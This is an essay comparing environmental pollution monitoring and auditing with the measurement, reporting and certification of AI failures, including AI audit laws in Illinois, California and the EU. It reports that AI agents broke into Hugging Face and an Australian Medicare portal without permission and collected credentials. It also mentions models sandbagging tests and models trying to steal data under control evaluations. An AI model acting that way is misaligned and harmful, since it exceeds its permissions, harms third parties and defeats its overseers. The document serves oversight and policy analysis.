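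The EPA used a model to estimate how much benzene would reach the fences if every refinery obeyed the existing rules, and found that none would exceed 9 micrograms per cubic meter. A higher reading therefore suggests that something is broken, though 9 was not chosen as a safe dose. An AI regulator could likewise pick a level of user complaints that a properly working system should not exceed and require an investigation above it, without settling how much harm is acceptable.

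However, an annual average can hide two weeks of high pollution. A refinery with benzene readings of 5 micrograms in 25 two-week periods and 109 in one has an annual average of 9. But 109 is nearly four times the level below which a federal health agency expects no appreciable non-cancer risk from breathing benzene for up to two weeks.

Measuring benzene also does not remove it. The Environmental Integrity Project (2020), a campaign group, found ten refineries above the action level in the third quarter of 2019, the highest at 49. The Inspector General later reported that 13 of 118 refineries had spent 20 or more weeks above it after first exceeding it. Five had failed to report data for at least two weeks, and some were using computer models to estimate how much benzene came from other sources, which could conceal an exceedance. Still, anyone living beside one of these refineries could look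 up its reported readings and complain about them, whereas people affected by a chatbot's failures have no similar record to consult.

### Money for the clean-up

Monitoring doesn't help much if a company pollutes and then goes bankrupt. For mines, governments deal with this by requiring money in advance. Under the federal coal-mining law of 1977, a company must post a bond before it gets a permit. The bond, often an insurer's guarantee, must cover the state's cost of restoring the land if the company doesn't.

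Suppose a mine will disturb 200 hectares and engineers expect restoration to cost $20,000 a hectare. The company posts a bond for $4 million. The state can release 60% of it once the company has refilled and regraded the land. The state keeps some of the rest until at least five years after the last planting, or ten in dry regions, to see whether the plants survive.

The bond backs a promise to clean up, which is easier to keep than a promise never to pollute. It works because engineers can estimate the cost of the cleanup, but it also depends on who guarantees it. Some states let big coal companies "self-bond", with only their own finances as security. Three of the biggest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with self-bonds outstanding.

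An AI developer could post a bond for work with a known price, such as keeping its records for five years after it closes or having a service find and remove sexual images. But no contractor could quote a price for retrieving a leaked model.

### The same six things for a chatbot

| What an inspector needs | Benzene at a refinery | A chatbot or agent |
|---|---|---|
| A named substance | Benzene | A harmful answer or action, with a separate definition for each kind of harm |
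| A known outlet | The fence | The developer's servers, or any computer that runs a copy of the model |
| A baseline | The lowest reading on the fence | What people would have done without the system |
| A limit | An action level of 9 micrograms per cubic metre | Usually none |
| A sampling method | A tube left out for 14 days | None that everyone accepts |
| Someone who must report | The refinery, every quarter | The developer, in some places and for the gravest incidents |

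The most awkward difference is probably that AI failures have no standard unit. A microgram of benzene is the same amount in Texas and Ohio. But suppose a chatbot gives one user 30 pieces of bad medical advice in a single conversation, and gives 30 other users one piece each. A regulator could count 60 bad answers, 31 bad conversations or the number of people who fell ill, and a company left to choose would prefer the smallest number.

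A developer can in principle sample everything its hosted chatbot writes, because all of it passes through servers that the developer or a contractor controls. No refinery can do this with the benzene it emits. But the chatbot samples are private conversations, some of them about illness, debt or divorce. An agent's failures may also happen on somebody else's computer, where the developer sees only the agent's side of the interaction.

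In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have had such thoughts anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some and harmed others. A refinery can account for background pollution by subtracting the lowest reading on its fence, but nobody knows how these 1.2 million people would have fared without ChatGPT.

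Harm is also harder to notice when it is thinly spread. Fish killed by pollution turn up in the same river, but if a popular app gives dangerous advice on doses to one in 10,000 of its 50 million users, the 5,000 people it endangers live in different countries, and few doctors will see more than one of them.

Finally, the product changes. If a developer releases a new model every quarter, and the first three each produce two harmful answers per million while the fourth produces ten, the annual average is four. By the time that average reflects the fourth model's higher rate, the developer may be selling a fifth.

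### Pollution without a pipe

Zinc in a pipe is easy to trace, but a lot of pollution is about as hard to trace as AI failure. Rain washes fertiliser off thousands of fields at once, and farmers need no permit for this runoff because the Clean Water Act does not class it as point-source pollution. Officials instead limit the total amount that can enter a body of water. In 2010 the EPA limited the nitrogen entering Chesapeake Bay to 185.9 million pounds a year and divided this among six states and Washington, D.C. The states rely heavily on subsidies to persuade farmers to cut their share, and they missed the nitrogen target for 2025.

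PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals found in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, went unmeasured for decades because factories discharged them under permits that mostly did not mention them. Environmental regulators could easily name zinc because people already knew it was harmful, but AI regulators should expect to overlook some harms, as happened with PFAS. In 2024 the EPA set a limit of 4 parts per trillion for the two best-known types at the tap, where people swallow them. It also listed both under the Superfund law, which can make polluters pay for a clean-up even if they took reasonable care.

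It is hard to prove that long exposure to a chemical caused a particular person's cancer. Neighbours of a DuPont plant in West Virginia faced this problem after the plant had released the chemical PFOA for decades. To settle a lawsuit, DuPont and the residents agreed to let three epidemiologists decide which diseases PFOA could cause. The epidemiologists used health data from about 69,000 people and by 2012 had found probable links to six diseases. DuPont had agreed not to dispute those links, so each patient had to prove only that PFOA had caused his or her own case. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million.

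English judges relaxed the rules further for asbestos. Workers who had breathed in fibres at several jobs and then developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, could not prove whose fibres had caused it. In 2002 the House of Lords let them recover damages from any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased their risk of the disease.

These methods could help with AI. A woman who can't tell which of three apps made a fake nude from her photograph is in much the same position as the asbestos workers, and a panel of scientists could study whether heavy use of a chatbot makes self-harm more likely. But the West Virginia scientists could measure PFOA in people's blood, while a panel on chatbots would depend on conversation records that the company may have deleted.

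### Counting Grok's pictures

Outsiders have managed to count one kind of AI failure. When users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, it posted the results from a public account. This is about as close as AI has come to an outfall, the point where a pipe discharges waste into a river or the sea. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

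The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok made over some 11 days. By the figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of children. The rest is multiplication:

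12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,000

The sample was big enough that chance could move the first estimate by only about 30,000 images either way, at 95% confidence. The second estimate depends on 101 images, so its range is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition is a bigger weakness. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH counted images of people in swimwear as sexualized and ignored the prompts. CCDH therefore could not distinguish images of real women undressed without their consent from images of women Grok had invented. The 3 million figure was soon treated as a count of victims anyway. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual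 in a summary that the log labels as AI-generated.

CCDH also used an AI tool to sort the pictures. Its errors would have little effect on the 65% figure but could greatly affect the count of sexualised children. If the tool wrongly flagged one picture in 400 as showing a sexualised child, and nobody checked the results, about 50 of the 101 would be mistakes.

Other counts produced different results. Conger and her colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) put the share showing people in "minimal attire" at 53%, in a sample that began a few days earlier. TechSpot (2026) cites a researcher who arrived at 85%. All four figures could be right, because they covered different dates and counted different things, but two laboratories testing the same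 water for zinc would not differ by a factor of two.

These figures also don't measure the filter's failure rate, because the samples contain images that Grok made and leave out requests it refused. Only the company knows how many requests Grok refused. Three million images could come from a filter that blocked 90% of 30 million requests or from one that blocked almost none.

The count also missed whatever Grok made in private. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of revealing images on X had fallen below 10% by mid-January, but that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit ones. A regulator who watched only the public account would have seen a large improvement, some of which may have come from users moving elsewhere.

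### How long two incidents stayed hidden

AI agents can fail without anyone outside the company knowing there is a failure to count. OpenAI's agents did so twice in the summer of 2026. They broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The dates for the first incident come from OpenAI's technical report, and most of those for the second come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

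| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July | OpenAI, while reviewing old records |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the owner | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from break-in to notice | 9 | 83 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 84 days for the Medicare portal, counting from 18 June, California time.

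The nine-day figure makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. Other agents were already reaching the internet without permission on 26 May, and a team at the company noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, so they shut the service down, made some repairs and restarted the tests two days later. The first of these signs came 55 days before 20 July. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

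OpenAI then found the connection partly by luck. An alarm about separate activity on 19 July led its staff to some Hugging Face passwords and keys that the agents had collected. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials, they learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it. It emailed the report to a public mailbox, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and also wanted to know why the government's own systems had detected nothing (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). The damage was slight, as OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate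 statistics and internal file names (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

Pollution results are also slow to appear, but they come out on a known date whether or not anyone suspects a leak. EPA's *Fenceline Monitoring Data Collection and Reporting* gives a refinery that collects its tubes on 14 January until 15 May to submit the benzene result, which the EPA then reviews for 30 days before publishing. That takes five months, much longer than Australia waited. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review billions of old test and training runs. Without that attack, probably nobody would know about the break-in today. The worst cases are the ones nobody has found, so these two discovered incidents can't show how long AI failures typically stay hidden.

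### Making failures easier to see

Incident-reporting laws shorten the wait between discovery and disclosure. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, and New York will allow 72 hours from January. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in on 12 August, California's deadline would have cut about two weeks from the 83 days, and New York's would have cut nearly four. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before discovery. The laws may not have applied, because both mainly cover catastrophic harm and this incident exposed some file names. Even if lawmakers lowered the threshold, companies would still report only the incidents they notice.

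Retained logs make it possible to find failures that everyone missed at the time. OpenAI could find the Medicare break-in in August because it still had the records from June. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which is long enough for a case like this but much too short for studying slow harms. Keeping logs also reduces users' privacy, as OpenAI objected when a New York court ordered it in 2025 to preserve even deleted conversations for a copyright case. Logs can't show whether a user acted on an answer, and the developer has none for copies of a model that run on other people's machines.

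Outside researchers can find problems that a company would prefer not to look for. Outsiders counted Grok's images by relying on public posts and on firms that collect them. Musk, who owns X, can make such research expensive. He sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research, and although a judge dismissed the case, an appeal was still pending in January. Marsh complains in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation's research into such images. EU law now gives approved researchers a right to some data from the largest platforms, but that does little to help them study private chats. Researchers can always test a chatbot themselves, as Offlimits did before its hearing in Amsterdam. Such tests can prove that a failure is possible, but they can't show how often it happens to other people.

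Evaluators who work inside the company could see the most. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them to another plant after some years so that they don't grow too friendly with the operators. Resident evaluators at AI companies would need similar access. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face attack, but according to Fortune (2026) it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The messages in May, the alarm in June and the discovery on 5 July all fell outside that week. An evaluator working inside OpenAI with permission to read everything might have caught them as they happened, if she knew what to look for among billions of runs. She would still not know what users did afterwards, such as whether someone who asked ChatGPT about chest pain had gone to a doctor.

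## What an outside auditor can sign today

An evaluator who works inside an AI company and reads its logs will eventually have to write a conclusion that other people can rely on. Most of the bounded claims about AI so far come from the companies themselves, or from researchers who choose their own tests and make no guarantees to anyone. A conclusion signed by an independent auditor would be worth more, provided the auditor has seen enough to justify it and it is about safety, but most of the new audit laws have the auditor sign a conclusion about something other than safety.

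### How a safety case is built

A safety case is the most developed format for an argument that an outsider could review. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the objective, which is the claim that the system is safe enough; the scope, which gives the conditions under which the claim holds; the evidence; and the arguments that connect the evidence to the claim. The developer has the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. The claim must also be about outcomes. Showing that the developer used the best available tests isn't enough, because a dangerous model might have failed them.

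One sketch of a safety case covers a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of the chatbot causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the chatbot isn't capable enough to cause one. Experts draw a red line for each dangerous ability, and the developer provides test results, a report from outside attackers and a forecast of how much the system could improve after release.

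The sketch is only an illustration and is not presented as a sound safety case, but it shows how far the evidence can fall short of the objective. If a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the inability argument is wrong, the objective holds only if the yearly risk in that event is below one in 100,000. Nothing in the sketch supports that figure. The reviewer could honestly sign a statement that the chatbot stayed below the red lines in the tests, but she would have trouble signing one that says the objective is met.

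A safety case has to be "defensible", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, put it, so much of a reviewer's work is attacking it. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt that would break a step in the argument if it turned out to be true. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and its evidence is that the model failed 48 of 50 test tasks. Here are some possible defeaters:

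| Doubt | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The model recognised the test and did worse on purpose. | Further training on similar tasks barely raises its score. |
| The testers wrote poor prompts. | Specialists in getting the most out of models do no better. |
| The 50 tasks leave out the step that novices find hardest. | Chemists who did not write the test agree that it covers the hard steps. |
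| Users will connect the model to better tools next year. | The model stays below the red line even with a margin for a year of improvements. |

The developer either answers each doubt about a safety claim or records it as open. The auditor can list the doubts she examined and state how well the developer answered them, but she can't certify that the list is complete.

Inability arguments are also becoming harder to make. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Developers in that position have to argue that their safeguards work. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues sketched such an argument for filters. Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past the filters, and the developer estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would stop.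 Korbak and colleagues sketched one for a model that works inside an AI company and might try to steal data. Testers build a version of the model that does try to steal data and check whether the company's controls stop it.

Companies have begun to call for such reviews. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 9 September 2026) committed OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety rules. On 28 September the company said that developers should have to produce safety cases before continuing frontier training runs. A review at that stage could prevent accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. But the model would still be changing, so the safety case would rely more on forecasts than one written before release.

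A safety case can also be completed and signed off while many hazards remain unresolved. Buhl and her colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the company had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had signed off the work anyway. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years.

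### "Low" risk

System cards, the reports developers publish with each major model, contain few absolute claims. A developer may rate misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, as "low". In a 2025 report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage human work, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". OpenAI's rules require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its own leadership decides what is sufficient.

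This wording is more honest than a promise that the model will never turn against its users, which a single incident would disprove, but it is also much harder to refute because nobody has said what rate "low" stands for. Two auditors could sign the same page even if one takes "low" to mean one chance in a million and the other takes it to mean one in a hundred.

METR, an outside research group, has already endorsed a rating of this kind. It reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and agreed with the overall rating, though it disputed parts of the reasoning. Agreement between informed people with different employers is useful evidence, but it is still a shared judgement, and a reader can't tell from it how many incidents to expect.

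Aviation regulators dealt with this problem by defining their terms with numbers. For aircraft, "extremely improbable" means one in a billion. If AI companies defined "low" in the same way, auditors would have something to check, although they would often find that the evidence can't support the number.

### Illinois

Illinois passed the first American law that requires large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. From January 2028, developers of the largest models must commission an audit every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

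Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor reports whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks. The report must also include a description of any material deviations and an assessment of the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor then signs to certify the results.

The developer writes the framework it is audited against. Suppose the framework requires the developer to test every model for knowledge of weapons and hold back any that scores above 60 on a scale the developer designed. If a model scores 55 and is released, the auditor can certify compliance even if most experts would have set the limit at 40. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". The law firm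 Akerman compares the Act to securities law, since it makes companies disclose what they do and leaves the public to judge. An auditor would probably start from a document like OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026.

The auditor may also have to examine evidence about the model itself, because she checks compliance with the whole section, which includes the same ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. Read literally, the section means she should report a published risk assessment if she finds it to be false, and she can hardly find that out without such evidence. The Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so she would mostly be judging whether the developer had grounds for its claims. That would still be much more useful than checking whether staff held the required meetings. Auditors may not read the Act this way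 unless the state's attorney general tells them to.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit provisions give a developer that passes no protection from lawsuits.

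### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. The first, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state from 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

The auditor must sign a statement that the audit "was conducted in accordance with the requirements of this chapter". She therefore vouches for her own procedure but not for the safety of the AI system. Elsewhere in the report, she must describe whether the company followed its own safety protocols and list what she didn't assess, along with any material gaps in her evidence or access. This list may be the most useful part of the report, because it stops a company from presenting a narrow audit as a broad one. However,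 AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company and doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The second law, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents it as a framework for third-party assessments of safety risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires these organisations to have expertise in assessing the risks of a system or model. But it defines an audit as a check on internal controls, in the same words as AB 1405, and no company has to hire one of the organisations. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would also have created "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially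 exceed the legal minimum, but the final law doesn't include them.

Legislators also changed what a company gains by passing an audit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill originally gave the developer of a certified model a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if the model injured someone. A victim already has to prove carelessness in a negligence case, and under that version the certificate would have counted against her from the start. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. A company can show the jury a clean report, and the victim's lawyer can point to its limitations or to a deficiency the company never repaired. The final law therefore gives companies a better reason to fix what the auditor finds than the presumption would have.

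### Europe and the White House

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. The provider checks that its system meets the Act's requirements on risk, data, accuracy and human oversight, signs a declaration saying so, and attaches the CE mark. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does all this without an outside auditor's signature. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

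Under the EU AI Act, an outside certifier, called a notified body, must help assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. In the biometric procedure, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can also test the system and demand access to the model's parameters if other checks prove insufficient. Of the current rules, this comes closest to having an outsider certify how a system performs. A certificate lasts no more than four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Authorities can still order changes to a system that complies with the Act but turns out to be dangerous. A general chatbot that isn't sold for a high-risk purpose doesn't need a conformity assessment.

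President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord can't be enforced in court, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

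| Rule | What the outsider examines | What the company gains by passing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the framework section, including the company's own plan | Nothing in the audit provisions |
| California AB 1405 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law, and whether the company followed its own protocols | Nothing in the text |
| California SB 813 | The same kind of controls, if the company volunteers | Evidence that a court may weigh |
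| EU AI Act, where a notified body takes part | Management, documentation and, if necessary, the system itself | Permission to sell, which authorities can later restrict |
| White House accord | Internal controls | No legal protection |

A bipartisan bill in the US House could add to this list. It would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors and require developers of the most powerful models to submit those models for security audits, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

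Checking a company against its own plan has some value. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and an auditor could have checked whether they responded to each one as the company's rules required. A published plan also gives critics something specific to criticize, and a company that sets weak limits has to do so in public. But a reader who sees the word "audited" will probably assume that someone checked whether the system is safe.

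### The case against certificates

Some safety engineers think that outsiders shouldn't certify these models at all. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, argues that when software is so complex that nobody understands what it should and shouldn't do, it becomes unsafe and nobody can sign off on its quality. The piece quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who calls a safe frontier model "an oxymoron". Harm depends on how people use a model and what they connect it to, so on this view a certificate for the model alone mainly helps the company keep its secrets.

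This argument is strong against certifying that a model is safe in general, but weaker against certifying one safeguard in one product under stated conditions, because the auditor then needs to understand only what she tested. AlgoSoc also recommends the safety methods of nuclear power and aviation, and both industries depend on licences and signatures.

Its other argument is about honesty. The Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut products contaminated with salmonella despite a certification system, and nine people died. When a test came back positive, staff repeated it until they got a negative result. An AI company could do the same when testing a filter. The auditor can prevent this by having the company register each test in advance and by reporting every result.

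But an auditor may be reluctant to insist if the company pays her. In 2008, the year the outbreak began, a private inspector hired by the peanut company rated one of its plants "superior". Illinois and California's SB 813 both forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, but the company still chooses the auditor and can replace her the next year. AB 1405 bars individual auditors from negotiating for a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for twelve months after the audit.

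A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how to make auditors' reports more accurate. Factories there hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants and published the results in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

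States could copy this by collecting a fee from AI developers and assigning the auditors themselves. The measurements would be harder to repeat than those for smoke, though a second team could rerun a sample of the tests. Qualified auditors are also scarce. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. Many of the people who know the subject best have worked for an AI developer or want to work for one.

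### Breast implants and the duty to look

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) showed how little a certifier can see while following the rules. PIP sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women, and many of the implants contained cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system under EU law. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected the implants or the company's business records. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010.

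Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed on medical advice, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes, it would have seen that PIP wasn't buying enough of the approved silicone. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive on medical devices required of a certifier.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the EU Court of Justice held that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read manufacturers' business records. But once a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left to national law the question of when a certifier that failed in its duties had to compensate patients.

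National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim that June because TÜV had received no warning of a problem. In a separate case in 2020, it accepted that a certifier can, in principle, be liable to patients. A Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021, although TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too. Under new EU rules adopted in 2017, certifiers must make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples of the product.

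The judgment doesn't bind anyone who audits AI models in Illinois, but its reasoning is a useful warning. An auditor who checks only documents may be safe from liability until she receives a sign that something is wrong. Such signs appear often in AI, because researchers and hobbyists constantly publish attacks on the leading models. If an auditor signs her report a week after someone posts a working attack on the system, she will struggle to argue that she had no reason to look beyond the documents.

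PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. An AI company could similarly tighten its filters for an auditor's account. To detect this, the auditor can test the live service through accounts that the company can't recognise, which is the equivalent of an unannounced visit, and compare the company's test reports with its server logs, which is the equivalent of reading the invoices.

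### One claim turned into a certificate

Suppose a company wants an auditor to certify that "our assistant cannot help make a weapon". No auditor should sign this, partly because it is already false. An assistant that explains how to sharpen a stick has helped make a weapon. An auditor could, however, sign something like the following.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2 of the assistant, text only, on the company's own website, with the filters recorded on 1 March 2027 |
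| Failure | An answer that two independent chemists judge to be accurate, practical help with making a chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Attacker assumed | One person with a science degree, using published methods, with 20 hours and no access to the model's weights |
| Test conditions | 60 such people, working separately on the live service through accounts the company could not identify, with a bonus for success |
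| Result | None succeeded |
| Rate and confidence | With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of such attackers would succeed within 20 hours |
| Not examined | Teams, specialists in attacking AI, automated attacks, company insiders and other types of weapon |
| Expiry | 1 September 2027 |
| Events that void it | A change to the model or its filters; a published attack that works; theft of the weights; any success the company fails to report to the auditor within 72 hours |

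Schedule 1 lists the chemicals the treaty restricts most tightly, including sarin and mustard gas. Using it replaces an argument about what counts as a weapon with a list that chemists can check, though the list won't cover a new poison.

The 5% comes from applying the 3/n rule to 60 testers. Each tester counts as one trial because attackers reuse what works, so one person's requests are not independent. If each tester sent 500 requests, counting every request as a trial would wrongly let the company claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, based on 30,000 attempts without a failure. A bound on the share of attackers who succeed is also closer to what the public wants to know. This bound assumes that the 60 testers resemble real attackers, but volunteers may be less persistent than someone with a grudge.

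At $100 an hour, the 1,200 hours of testing would cost $120,000. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor would need 299 testers and about $600,000, which a large developer could easily afford. A company might prefer the word "low", since even 5% may alarm customers. The advantage of stating a number is that somebody could prove the certificate wrong, for example by repeating the test with 60 new people and finding that ten succeed.

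The developer could use this certificate as one piece of evidence in a safety case. Suppose 200 people like the assumed attacker try each year, and one in a hundred of those who get an answer builds a working weapon. If fewer than 5% get an answer, the assistant would contribute to fewer than one weapon every ten years. The auditor has tested the 5% figure, but the other two numbers are guesses that police or intelligence agencies could make better. If every such weapon killed 1,000 people, the result would be a million times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The developer would need much stronger evidence, or would have to show that few people try and that most of them fail for other reasons.

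The auditor can't know what the company will do after she leaves, so the company also has to promise in writing to keep the recorded filters running, report successful attacks and stop displaying the certificate once it is void. A regulator could enforce that promise without proving that anyone had built a weapon.

Companies change their filters so often that a certificate voided by any change might not last until its expiry date. Under the EU's AI Act, planned changes to a high-risk system don't count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in its first assessment. The auditor could similarly approve a list of minor updates in advance, provided each new version passes a shorter test before release. An update outside the list, such as a new model or a feature that lets users upload pictures, would require all 60 testers again.
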